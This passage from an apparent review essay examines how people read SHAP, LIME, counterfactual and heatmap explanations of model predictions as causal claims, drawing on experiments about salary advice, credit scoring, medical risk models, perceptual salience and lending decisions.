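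A more serious problem is that the story may have hinted at the expected answer. Participants in the explanation group read that they had found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom. They then read, nine times, that Tom would have received a better prediction with the factor in question. People generally assume that what they are told is relevant, so some participants may have concluded that they should use this information. The prediction group read the same story, but no sentence linked a particular factor to a better result. The explanation group's higher ratings could therefore partly reflect participants doing what they thought the task required.

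Even a real change in causal belief could be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a factor affects salary. They also think that such a factor would change the model's prediction 60 per cent of the time if it were a cause, and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. On learning that it does change the prediction, they should raise their estimate to 25 per cent. Prediction is some evidence of causation, although the flour example shows how weak that evidence can be.

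Tešić and Hahn call the change in belief unjustified because AI systems of this kind learn associations. However, they made up the explanations for the experiment, and no data exist on how much an office plant affects Tom's salary. The explanations moved people's advice in the direction that a causal reading predicts, but the experiment did not measure how far people ended up from the truth, which a measure of overattribution would require. A stronger test would use factors with known effects and ask people to estimate how much an intervention would change an outcome.

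Many experiments on explanations don't measure beliefs about the world. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reports four such experiments, in which participants studied an AI system's decisions with explanations, rated how helpful the explanations were, and then predicted the system's decisions in new cases. Good predictions show that people have learned something about the model, but someone can predict its decisions perfectly and still be wrong about what causes the outcome.

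The salary experiments tested only counterfactual explanations, each of which named a single factor and a favourable result. A SHAP panel shows several features at once, with numbers or bars, and usually proposes no change. Tešić and Hahn suggest that simple explanations may influence causal beliefs more than complex ones do, so a panel with six features might have a weaker effect. They also expect stronger effects when people know less about the subject. Most people know a good deal about salaries and can judge without an algorithm whether an office plant matters. A counsellor who sees "social integration subsidy" on a screen has much more room to form a new belief.

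### From attributions to advice

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides evidence on SHAP itself, from interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at the case of Alex, an applicant who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network. The three explanations were SHAP values for the model's six features, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

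The participants saw one explanation at a time and answered four questions about each: which features had affected the score most, whether a feature's current value had raised or lowered it, what would happen to the score if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. The first two questions can be answered from SHAP values, and all nine participants answered them correctly. SHAP values do not show what would happen if a feature changed, but four participants used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to work this out, and three used the signs to decide what Alex should do. One of them reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

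This reasoning works for only some features. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for each year that someone has held an account and subtracts 2 points for each recent loan application. The average applicant has held an account for five years and made three applications, while Alex has held one for three years and made five applications. The panel therefore shows −4 points for both features. A longer account history would raise his score and more applications would lower it, but a reader can tell this only by knowing something about credit.

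Participants drew similar conclusions from the other explanations. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual mattered most to the original score. All nine judged importance by the shape or steepness of the curves. Xuan and colleagues conclude that when an explanation lacks information people need, people tend to make an assumption about how the explanation works and infer an answer from it.

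Showing participants the missing information did not reliably solve the problem. When they saw all three explanations together, the screen contained the answer to every question. But one participant had already judged importance from the curves and took the SHAP values as confirmation. Another could not make sense of the SHAP values and relied on the curves for everything. The researchers therefore built the tool the paper is named after, which alerts people when an explanation cannot answer their question.

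The interviews are closer to the employment counsellors' situation than the salary experiments are, because they used SHAP values for an individual case. But every question was about the model's score. A participant who thought that raising a feature would raise Alex's score could be wrong about the model without having any view on what makes people repay their debts. Reading a contribution as advice about changing a feature is close to reading it causally, but the interviews did not test whether participants made that inference. The interviewers also asked what Alex could change, which invites suggestions. Nine interviews can show that a misreading occurs and how people arrive at it, but not how common it is.

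An earlier and larger study gives a better idea of frequency, although it did not use SHAP. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK to interpret explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation, including a counterfactual and a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

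The importance chart showed how much each feature mattered to the model's predictions, but not whether it raised or lowered them. People could use the chart to judge whether glucose was the most important feature, and 68 per cent answered this type of question correctly. It could not tell them whether increasing body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, but the study's regression results imply that only about one person in five recognised this. Random guessing among the three answers would have produced one in three, so people were favouring a definite answer. Those who gave one were also significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

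Counterfactual explanations misled fewer people, with 39 per cent recognising that these did not show which features were most important. But only 53 per cent correctly judged the statements that the counterfactuals gave enough information to assess. Xuan and colleagues see a general pattern in which people also infer too much from explanations they find easy to understand. The evidence for a general rule is limited, because the study covered only four kinds of explanation and asked different questions about each, which may not have been equally difficult.

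Readers may also have made the mistake about body mass index by reasoning from the world to the model, the opposite direction from a causal reading. Many people know that a high body mass index is a risk factor for diabetes, and they may have answered "true" because they assumed that the model reflected this, rather than because of anything they learned from the chart. Employment counsellors could do the same if they saw "college education" on the panel and assumed, before checking the sign, that it had lowered the man's risk. To tell the two kinds of reasoning apart, a study would have to ask people what they believed about the disease before and after they saw the chart.

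### Researchers as readers

Even people with statistical training often fail to distinguish the model from the world in their published conclusions. In their revised review of 181 business papers, Ragodos and colleagues found that 42.5 per cent treated SHAP or LIME results as evidence about relationships in the data. The rate was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the rest. The researchers classified the papers by comparing human judgements with those of a language model and resolving the disagreements.

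Nearly all the papers ranked features by importance, and three-quarters interpreted whether features raised or lowered the prediction. Both are legitimate ways to describe a model, but they become a problem when presented as findings about customers. In one example from Ragodos and colleagues, researchers used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. In another, researchers presented SHAP values as showing what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and used them to recommend actions to managers. Participants made the same kind of inference when they advised Tom to buy a plant, but the researchers had real data and readers who might follow their advice.

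A review of published papers measures what researchers write, which may differ from what they believe. An author may write "drives" to mean "predicts" while knowing that the evidence is not causal. The review also counts claims of association alone, so its figures are an upper limit on the explicitly causal claims in these papers. However, readers could take even a careful statement about association as causal.

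Ragodos and colleagues also tested how often such conclusions would be correct. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, how strongly the features were correlated, and how many curved relationships and interactions affected the outcome. Because they had written the equations that produced the outcomes, they could compare the explanations with the truth. They measured how often an explanation correctly indicated whether a change in a feature would raise or lower the outcome. They also scored how closely the explanation's ranking of the features matched their true ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

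On average, both SHAP and LIME did well, and SHAP was better at finding the direction of effects. But both did badly on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's ranking score fell to about 0.5, and LIME found the right direction only about half the time, no better than chance. A researcher with one real dataset has no true equation for comparison, so they cannot easily tell whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

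Predictive accuracy helps, but it does not guarantee that a model's explanation is right about the world. For each dataset, Ragodos and colleagues took ten models whose accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Agreement between the models' explanations was a useful sign that a ranking was right (the correlation was 0.79 for SHAP), but a much weaker sign that SHAP had the direction of the effects right (0.33).

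These tests were also easier than most real problems. The simulation calculated each outcome from the features, so the data had no unrecorded common causes like the customers' need for the product, and no feature was a consequence of the outcome. When SHAP failed, it was mainly because correlated features could stand in for each other or because the model had not learned the relationships accurately. Good average results under these conditions do not show that the hotel researchers were right about their guests.

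Some researchers do keep the two questions separate. Ragodos and colleagues mention a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether a restaurant survived, and then used a causal inference method to estimate their effects.

### Description and explanation in medicine

The word "explanation" may be part of the problem. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between three purposes of statistical models. A model can describe patterns in data, such as which characteristics are more common among women with breast cancer. It can predict an outcome for a new patient. Or it can explain, which here means estimating causes and effects, such as how a patient's risk would change if he stopped smoking. Carriero and colleagues argue that SHAP and similar methods belong with description, despite their name.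 A prediction model learns patterns from the patients in its data, so an account of how the model works also describes those patterns.

Patients and doctors usually want more than that. When a cardiologist tells a patient that his risk of heart disease is high, the patient is likely to ask why and what he can do about it. A list of SHAP values seems to answer both questions. To show how badly such a list can mislead, Carriero and colleagues simulated 20,000 hospital patients, some of whom have kidney disease. In the simulation, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Age and diabetes also cause kidney disease, and some patients take insulin because they have diabetes. The model's inputs include smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin, but not diabetes.

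The model performed well on new simulated patients. In 80 per cent of pairs, it gave the patient with kidney disease a higher risk than the patient without it. But the SHAP values were a poor guide to causes. Insulin ranked as the most important feature because it was the model's only sign of diabetes, even though it has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. A patient who stopped taking insulin on this evidence could become seriously ill. Smoking ranked last because it added little to predictions that already used blood pressure.

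Age had the wrong sign, so older patients appeared to be at lower risk of kidney disease. Everyone in the data was in hospital, and both age and kidney disease make people more likely to be there. Younger people have fewer other reasons to be in hospital, so those who are there are more likely to have kidney disease. This is collider bias, as in the breakfast example, with hospital admission as the collider. Because every patient had been admitted, admission is not a feature and could never appear on a panel. To spot the bias, a reader would have to know how the researchers selected the patients.

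Carriero and colleagues did not test how doctors or patients read such explanations, so their example shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. They point out that medical researchers have long made the same mistake without SHAP, by reading every coefficient in an ordinary regression table as a causal effect when the study was designed to estimate at most one. Epidemiologists call this the "Table 2 fallacy". A simpler or more transparent model would therefore not prevent the mistake.

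The causal reading can also make doctors reject a good model. People often argue for explanations on the grounds that experts can check a model's reasoning against what they know. A doctor who knows that kidney disease becomes more common with age would probably take the reversed sign for a fault. But among hospital patients like those in the simulation, older people do have a lower rate of the disease, and a model that left this out would predict less well.

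## How attention and salience inflate the causes on display

A doctor who rejects the kidney model because age has the wrong sign is reacting to one entry in a list. Short lists encourage such reactions because they focus the reader's attention on a few features and omit the rest. Some of the causal weight people give to displayed features may come from this focus alone.

The proposed mechanism begins when the software displays a few features beside the rating. The counsellor thinks about each one, so these are the first causes that come to mind when she later considers what is keeping the man out of work. She then attributes less of his unemployment to causes that aren't on the panel, such as his years in a shrinking industry.

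Position, colour or size could make a feature stand out even if it did not conflict with the counsellor's beliefs. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how prominence affects causal judgement, mostly by showing people conversations.

### Seats, cameras and word order

In 1975 Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske had two people talk face to face while observers sat in a circle around them. The observers gave a larger causal role to the person whose face they could see better, according to the short summary in *Perceptual Salience*. Those who could see both people clearly thought the two were about equally influential.

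*Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the same idea with higher stakes. Three cameras filmed one staged interrogation, in which a detective questioned a woman until she confessed to stealing clothing from a shopping centre. Twenty-four people each watched one of the recordings and rated how far the detective had coerced her, on a nine-point scale. The average was 3.13 when the camera faced the suspect, 4.75 when it showed both people equally and 6.75 when it faced the detective. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect also attributed her behaviour more to her character and less to her situation. All three groups were about equally confident in their ratings.

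The groups were small, but Lassiter and colleagues later ran a long series of experiments with other crimes and with a confession based on a real transcript. By 2002 psychologists had a name for the phenomenon, which *Illusory causation* (2002) defines as the tendency to "overattribute causality to a given stimulus when it is salient". Wan and colleagues later used a very similar phrase for explanations of predictions.

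However, seating and camera angle affect what observers can see as well as who is prominent. Someone who can see a face can also see its expressions, so these observers had better evidence about one person than about the other. For example, a viewer who watches a detective glare for five minutes learns something about coercion that a viewer looking over the detective's shoulder misses. Some of the difference in ratings could therefore come from this extra information rather than from attention.

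Changing the word order avoids most of this problem, because a sentence can state the same facts in either order. In *Salience and the Cognitive Mediation of Attribution*, Smith and Miller (1979) gave 84 students sixteen short descriptions of events, such as turnips disgusting a woman called Penny. Some students read that the turnips disgust Penny, and others that Penny is disgusted by the turnips. Pryor and Kriss had earlier shown that people more quickly recognise whichever comes first in the sentence. Further sentences gave evidence about the cause, for example that the turnips disgust almost everybody, which points to the turnips, or that almost nobody else minds them, which points to Penny.

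The students rated how far the person and the object had each caused the event, and Smith and Miller subtracted the object's rating from the person's. The score could range from −10 (the object was entirely responsible) to +10 (the person was). It averaged 2.03 when the person came first and 1.32 when the object did, a significant difference of 0.71 points. The evidence moved the same score by 6.82 points, from −1.74 to 5.08. So prominence shifts causal judgement even when the facts stay the same, but in this experiment its effect was about a tenth that of relevant evidence.

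A panel of features is more like these sentences than like a face across a table, because it has little to interpret visually, and most of the counsellor's evidence about the man is in words. The camera studies may therefore overstate how much a panel could distort her judgement. But Smith and Miller's students had clear evidence in front of them, whereas a counsellor often has to decide with very little, so a small bias from the panel might affect her decision more.

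### Whether careful readers escape

Smith and Miller tested whether salience works only on people who answer without thinking. If so, a professional who takes her time should be safe. They divided the students into three groups of 28. The first group only marked the rating scales. The second wrote down one explanation before rating each event, and the third wrote several, 3.1 on average, and chose the best.

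The effect of word order did not differ detectably among the groups (p = 0.46), but each group had so few students that the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction. More thought did reduce the effect of the evidence, which moved the average score by 8.3 points in the first group and only 4.6 in the third. Perhaps students who had come up with several explanations of their own relied less on the facts they had read.

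*Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, 2002) reports that the bias with the videotapes also survived when viewers deliberated, were warned beforehand, paid more attention to the confession's content or watched a longer confession. Each of these might still have reduced it.

But the effect has limits. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* (1983) reports two experiments in which 146 students watched a conversation with one speaker more visually prominent than the other. In the first, some students expected the issue under discussion to affect them personally. The second compared students who were already more or less involved in the issue. In both, the ratings of highly involved students reflected the arguments, whichever speaker was more prominent, while the other students were influenced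 more by visual prominence.

These results are compatible if caring about a question differs from being told to think hard about it. The involved students had a reason to attend to what both people were saying and not just to the prominent speaker. Smith and Miller's students put more effort into Penny and the turnips but had no stake in the answer. It is hard to say which group a counsellor resembles, because she may care a great deal about the man's future but have only ten minutes to read his file.

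### Memory and the causes left out

A prominent cause may seem stronger because people remember more about what they have looked at, and later treat whatever they remember as important. Fiske, Kenny and Taylor (1982) examined this possibility in two experiments, reported in *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution*. They considered both better visual recall of the prominent person and recall of details that people regard as typical of someone who influences events, which might include interrupting or changing the subject.

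The usual comparison of group averages seemed to support visual recall as the explanation, because prominence increased both how much people remembered and how much influence they assigned. But the same pattern would appear if prominence affected memory and judgement separately, so Fiske and colleagues fitted statistical models of the whole chain, from prominence through memory to judgement. In these models, simple visual recall was an implausible link between prominence and judgement, but recall of details that suggested influence remained plausible, especially when the details were visual.

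For the panel, this means the entry "college education" would have to bring to mind reasons why a degree might keep someone out of work, not just be remembered. An unexpected entry seems well suited to doing this, because the counsellor has to find a reason for it before it makes sense.

The evidence on memory is mixed. In *Imaging empathy and causal attribution*, people's memory of an imagined scenario was unrelated to the causes they assigned, and the paper concludes that recall is unlikely to explain causal judgements in such cases. Other experiments suggest that the effect starts earlier, in perception. *Illusory causation* describes four studies which suggest that people take in prominent information differently from the start. In *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions*, having viewers picture the victim while they watched disrupted the camera perspective bias, but having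 them rehearse an eight-digit number did not. Picturing the victim uses the same mental resources as seeing.

Memory seems to play a larger part with sentences. Smith and Miller found that word order and evidence both influenced how students later recalled the events, and that this recall was related to the causes they gave. In their second study, delaying the causal questions increased the effect of salience. A counsellor who reads the panel in the morning and decides in the afternoon might therefore be more affected by salience than one who decides at once.

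The last part of the mechanism, in which undisplayed causes lose weight, needs separate evidence, because people could give one cause more weight without giving another less. In Smith and Miller's data, ratings of the person and the object correlated at −0.47, so students who blamed one more tended to blame the other less. Smith and Miller suspect their materials encouraged this, since the evidence always pointed to one or the other. A job seeker's difficulties can have many causes at once, so a counsellor need not discount one cause to credit another.

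A short list could also satisfy people too soon. Tania Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) reports that people preferred to explain a pair of symptoms by one disease rather than two, and needed disproportionate evidence before accepting two. Choosing a simple but unlikely explanation could also lead them to overestimate how common its cause was. This preference would help explain why a reader with six plausible causes stops looking for a seventh. But Lombrozo's participants compared explanations that each accounted for both symptoms, whereas a panel of six features leaves much of a prediction unexplained.

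### What stands out in an explanation

Evidence from actual explanation displays is newer. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied heatmaps, which colour each word of a text according to its importance to a model's prediction. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from English reviews, which a model had supposedly classified as positive or negative. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades of red were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from the effects of the word itself across 7,500 ratings.

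Colour had by far the strongest influence, so people were mostly reading the heatmap as intended. Yet other things that should have made no difference also affected the ratings:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured box.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than neutral ones with the same colour.
- A word in a longer sentence received lower ratings.
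- The same shade seemed more important when the other words in the sentence were paler.

Word length also mattered in a second study, which gave 25 German speakers a fact-checking task. It mattered again in a third, which used a real attribution method instead of random colours. The effect of paler neighbours appeared in the third study but not in the German one. If people judge each entry against the others on the screen, shortening a panel by removing a strong feature could make the remaining ones seem stronger, although their numbers have not changed.

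Participants' comments suggest how their own opinions affected their ratings. One could not see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". This person understood the heatmap but followed their own judgement instead. Schuff and colleagues describe this as replacing a hard question, what mattered to the model, with an easier one, what would matter to the participant.

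The effect of word length looks more like a matter of perception, because it disappeared when bar charts replaced the coloured boxes. The words were just as long, but their length no longer determined how much colour people saw. This is good evidence that a display can make an entry seem more important through appearance alone. However, people in these studies judged importance to the model and made no claims about causes in the world.

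Better charts may not remove causal errors either. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed 546 people house price predictions explained with three common charts of SHAP values, then quizzed them on the size and direction of the contributions and how they add up. People did as well with bar charts as with waterfall plots, which place the bars end to end to show how they add up to the prediction. They seemed to do worse with force plots, which set positive and negative contributions against each other along one line. Collaris and colleagues mention that chart design can affect how people perceive causality, but they measured only how well people understood the model.

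### Which features people use

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) investigated, among other things, whether people concentrate on a few entries. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output, for example whether it had classed a wine as high or low quality. Each case had only five attributes, such as alcohol and acidity, and the screen always showed all five values. Some students saw no explanation. Others saw either how strongly each attribute supported the model's prediction or signed attributions, which showed support in one direction and opposition in the other.

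Even students without an explanation narrowed their attention. One assumed that a single attribute had something to do with quality and said, "I'm ignoring the rest." Some students who saw unsigned scores concentrated on the attributes with the largest scores and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values. Everyone who saw signed attributions added them up roughly. They often looked only at the largest bars, turning to the smaller ones when the result was close.

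Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 people online and worked out which of these strategies best fitted each person's answers. When people had unsigned scores, the following shares fitted each strategy, depending on the dataset:

| Strategy | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Estimate each attribute's direction and add up the scores | 37–39% |
| Concentrate on the attributes with the largest scores | 18–37% |
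| Ignore the explanation and use a fixed few attributes | 22–35% |
| Use patterns in the scores and ignore the attribute values | 3–7% |

These shares are inferred from people's answers, and for about one person in seven, no strategy fitted their answers better than random guessing. Still, a substantial minority seem to have ignored the explanation despite its prominent display.

If people narrow five attributes to one or two without any help, the counsellor probably narrows her ninety-five facts to a shortlist of her own, and the panel may replace it. The panel's shortlist could be better or worse than hers, so a fair test has to compare her judgement with the panel to her judgement without it, not to an ideal of complete attention.

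Concentrating on the largest bars was also sensible in this task, because the bars show what moved the output that people were trying to predict. Adding up the scores gave the most accurate answers, but the same strategy would be an error if people used it to answer a question about causes. Because every attribute stayed on the screen, the study could not show how people treat facts that a panel leaves out.

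### When the explanation follows the picture

With images, the explanation itself may favour whatever is already prominent. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the animal. In another, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it predicted nothing. In the third, the models never saw a watermark during training.

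The models learned different things. Those trained with the helpful watermark correctly ranked a dog picture above a cat picture about 92 per cent of the time when the watermark still distinguished the animals, but only 79 per cent when it no longer did. The researchers then ran five attribution methods on test pictures with and without the watermark, and compared the importance of the watermarked area with the average for the whole picture.

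All five methods highlighted the watermark under all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the watermark area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The results resembled those of an edge-detection filter, a simple formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model.

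The highlighted watermarks did affect the output. Models trained without watermarks ranked about 90 per cent of pairs correctly on clean pictures and 85 per cent when watermarks were mostly on dogs. But people often use such maps to find out whether a model has learned a bad shortcut, and the map was nearly useless for that. It looked much the same whether the model had learned to rely on the watermark or had never been trained on one.

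A person looking at the map could easily make this worse, because a watermark catches the eye even without added colour. When the map highlights it too, the viewer seems to have two independent reasons to think it matters, though both may come from the same sharp edges. If the map would highlight the watermark whether or not the model had learned to use it, the highlight should not change her opinion about what the model learned, but it is likely to feel like confirmation. Clark and colleagues tested models, not viewers, so the size of this combined effect is unknown. Their finding also concerns pictures. A job seeker's record has no edges or bright patches, so there is no reason to expect SHAP to favour "college education" because it would catch a counsellor's eye.

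### Other reasons for the same change

People might give more weight to displayed features for reasons that have little to do with attention. One is that people ordinarily assume a speaker mentions what matters. If a colleague described the man's situation and listed six problems, the counsellor would reasonably suppose that any others were minor, and she may treat the panel the same way. Schuff and colleagues discuss this for marked text, where readers ask themselves who marked it and why, and interpret the marks accordingly.

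For the employment service's panel, the assumption that absent features are unimportant would be only partly right. Any feature missing from a high-risk panel must have raised the estimated risk less than the six shown, but it could also have strongly lowered it. A counsellor who made this assumption could therefore overlook the strongest point in the man's favour. This could happen even if she divided her attention evenly, because the mistake would come from a reasonable inference about the list.

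People may also be learning from the panel, since a model trained on thousands of cases can reveal patterns that one counsellor has never noticed. It can even be rational to give other causes less weight. Suppose a job seeker has been out of work for a year, and the only possible causes are prejudice against older applicants and the decline of his industry. Either would be enough by itself, and before considering the outcome the counsellor gives each an independent probability of 50 per cent. Since at least one must be present, the probability of industry decline rises to 67 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.75). If she then becomes certain that prejudice is present, it falls back to 50 per cent, because prejudice alone is enough to explain the outcome.

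So a shift from undisplayed to displayed causes doesn't by itself mean that someone has made an error. The arithmetic in this example is correct, and someone would be making a mistake only if they became certain about prejudice because "over 56" appeared on a screen.

The three accounts make different predictions if researchers change the display in ways that add no information:

| Change to the display | Attention | Assumption about the speaker | Learning |
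|---|---|---|---|
| All features are visible, and readers know that the coloured ones were chosen by lot | Coloured features gain weight | No change | No change |
| A deliberately chosen list repeats only what readers already know about the model | Listed features gain weight | Listed features gain weight | No change |
| Readers know that a list of six was drawn by lot | Missing features lose weight | Missing features keep their weight | Missing features change only if the listed ones teach readers something relevant |

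Some existing results bear on these predictions. The effect of word length in the heatmaps fits the attention account best, because a word's length doesn't indicate its importance to the model and nobody chose longer words to make a point. Assumptions about a speaker can't easily explain the seating experiment, since a seat conveys no message, but better information about the visible person could explain part of it. Word order in Smith and Miller's sentences adds no facts, though readers may think that writers put the main topic first. In the salary experiments by Tešić and Hahn, every factor received the same emphasis, so competition among the factors for attention cannot explain why the counterfactuals changed people's advice. Learning and assumptions about relevance are better candidates. More than one process probably contributes, and how much each contributes probably depends on the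 display.

Data on eye movements or memory would test the attention account more directly. Schuff and colleagues recorded ratings, comments and the time people took, while Bin Rawshan and colleagues recorded predictions and what people said while reasoning. Neither study measured where people looked or what they later remembered of facts outside the explanation. People also look longer at things they already consider important, so eye tracking alone could not show whether attention leads them to give something more causal weight. To test that, researchers would have to direct attention at random, for instance by briefly highlighting one entry, and see whether people then gave that entry more causal weight.

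A memory test could separate attention from assumptions about relevance. Counsellors would read the man's whole file and then the panel. Then, without either in front of them, they would write down what they remembered about him and what they thought was keeping him out of work. If the panel draws attention away from other causes, counsellors who saw it should be less likely than those who didn't to recall his years in a shrinking industry. If they remember those years well but now think them unimportant, they have inferred from the list that those years don't matter.

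## How explanations change the weight people give to information

Researchers can estimate how much weight someone gives to a fact from that person's decisions, without knowing where they looked or what they remember. If a lender turns down competitive people more often than less competitive people who are otherwise similar, competitiveness has weight in her decisions. If that weight grows among lenders who see explanations of a model's predictions, but not among lenders who see only the predictions, the explanations are probably the reason. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, used this approach with 607 members of the public, then asked 153 property experts to state their beliefs before and after seeing explanations.

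### Lending to strangers

In the first study, each participant was an investor with 10 monetary units, which counted towards their pay. If the investor kept the money, she and the borrower each ended the round with 10 units. If she invested it, the borrower had 30 units and could either keep them all, leaving her with nothing, or repay her, so that both ended with 20. To maximise her expected earnings, an investor should invest whenever repayment was more likely than not.

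The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay. Before each decision, the investor saw ten facts about the borrower: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, competitiveness, patience, gender, whether they had younger siblings, and whether they had older siblings. Bauer and colleagues wanted traits that help predict repayment but that few people have strong opinions about.

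The experiment had three stages:

1. Investors made ten decisions without help.
2. They made twenty decisions about new borrowers, with a model's prediction of whether each would repay. About half of the investors also saw a LIME explanation, with a green bar for each trait that counted towards repayment and a red bar for each that counted against it. Longer bars meant stronger evidence.
3. They made ten more decisions without help, about the same borrowers as in the first stage.

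Investors did not learn which borrowers had repaid until the end, so good or bad experiences with borrowers could not have changed their decisions. Practice could have changed their decisions, but both groups had the same amount of it.

*Supplementary material*, the online appendix to Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz's paper, gives the weights for each stage. A weight here is the change in the likelihood of investing, on a standardised scale, associated with a higher value of a trait when the other traits stay the same. A negative weight means that investors were less likely to invest in people with more of the trait.

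| Trait | What investors saw in stage 2 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Predictions only | −0.039 | −0.020 | −0.044 |
| Competitiveness | Predictions and explanations | −0.035 | −0.096 | −0.087 |
| Patience | Predictions only | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Patience | Predictions and explanations | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Agreeableness | Predictions only | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
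| Agreeableness | Predictions and explanations | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.078 |

Competitiveness and patience had the largest effects on the model's predictions, and explanations increased the weight investors gave to both, compared with predictions alone. Bauer and colleagues report a 240 per cent increase for competitiveness while the explanations were on the screen. Predictions alone made investors rely less on the traits, whereas explanations made them rely more on competitiveness. The estimated difference between these changes is 0.084, which is 240 per cent of the original weight of 0.035. Among investors who saw explanations, the weight itself rose by 174 per cent. The same method gives a 94.6 per cent increase for patience. Its weight fell slightly among these investors, but much further among those who saw only predictions.

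When they no longer saw explanations, people still gave competitiveness 148.6 per cent more weight than at the start, and patience 59.4 per cent more. Both figures are simple comparisons of the third stage with the first. Predictions alone had no lasting effect of this kind.

Investors had relied most on agreeableness, but the explanations indicated that this trait barely affected the model's predictions. Investors gave it much less weight while they could see the explanations, then almost as much as before once they could not. Bauer and colleagues conclude that explanations strengthened beliefs they agreed with but did not dislodge a strong belief they contradicted. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Between the first and third stages, the weight of agreeableness fell by 0.023 relative to the other group, with a standard error of 0.016. The data are therefore compatible with anything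 from a slight rise to a lasting fall of more than half.

Before and after the second stage, investors also chose three traits to see for one additional borrower, which gave another measure of the traits they valued. Among those who saw explanations, the share who chose competitiveness rose from 56.5 to 74.1 per cent, and the share who chose patience rose from 20.6 to 28.2 per cent. The share who chose agreeableness again did not change significantly.

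Openness lost nearly all its weight with investors after they saw the explanations. Bauer and colleagues suggest that investors can process only a limited amount of information and were focusing on competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. That would resemble the narrowed attention that salience theory predicts. But the explanations showed a bar for every trait, so the study cannot show whether people neglect facts that an explanation leaves out.

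### Why the investors' decisions got worse

A decision was correct if the investor lent to someone who repaid or refused to lend to someone who would not have repaid. The explanations led investors to make correct decisions less often, both while they could see the explanations and afterwards.

| What investors saw in stage 2 | Correct in stage 1 | Correct in stage 2 | Correct in stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
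| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Bauer and colleagues traced the loss in the second stage to the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, investors who saw explanations overrode it and kept their money 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for investors who saw only predictions. Their decisions in these cases were correct 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.9 per cent in the other group. For the remaining borrowers, the two groups overrode positive predictions at similar rates, 23 and 19.4 per cent.

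Investors may have counted competitiveness twice. Suppose the average borrower has a 75 per cent chance of repaying, and the model subtracts 20 points for this borrower's competitiveness and adds 5 for everything else. The result is 60 per cent, so the model predicts repayment. An investor who sees the long red bar for competitiveness might treat it as further evidence, although the prediction already includes it. If she lowers her estimate by another 20 points, she ends up at 40 per cent and keeps her money.

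A cautious investor could have a more sensible reason to override the model. The screen showed a prediction that the borrower would probably repay, but no probability, so a long red bar could suggest that the prediction was a close call. Refusing to invest was still nearly always a mistake in these cases. The share of correct decisions almost exactly matches the share of investments in both groups, which implies that nearly all the highly competitive borrowers predicted to repay did so.

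In the first stage, the investors were already wary of competitive people, lending to 56.3 per cent of the most competitive borrowers and 69.5 per cent of the others. Yet the two groups repaid at almost the same rate, 77.4 and 79.8 per cent. The explanations made this misplaced caution worse, and it lasted into the third stage, when investors who had seen explanations lent to only 44.7 per cent of the most competitive borrowers.

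The LIME values may still have been correct. Like the bowl's weight in the flour example, competitiveness may have helped the model only in combination with other traits. Investors who remembered that competitiveness counted heavily against borrowers, but not what offset it in the model, were left with one part of a calculation that worked only as a whole.

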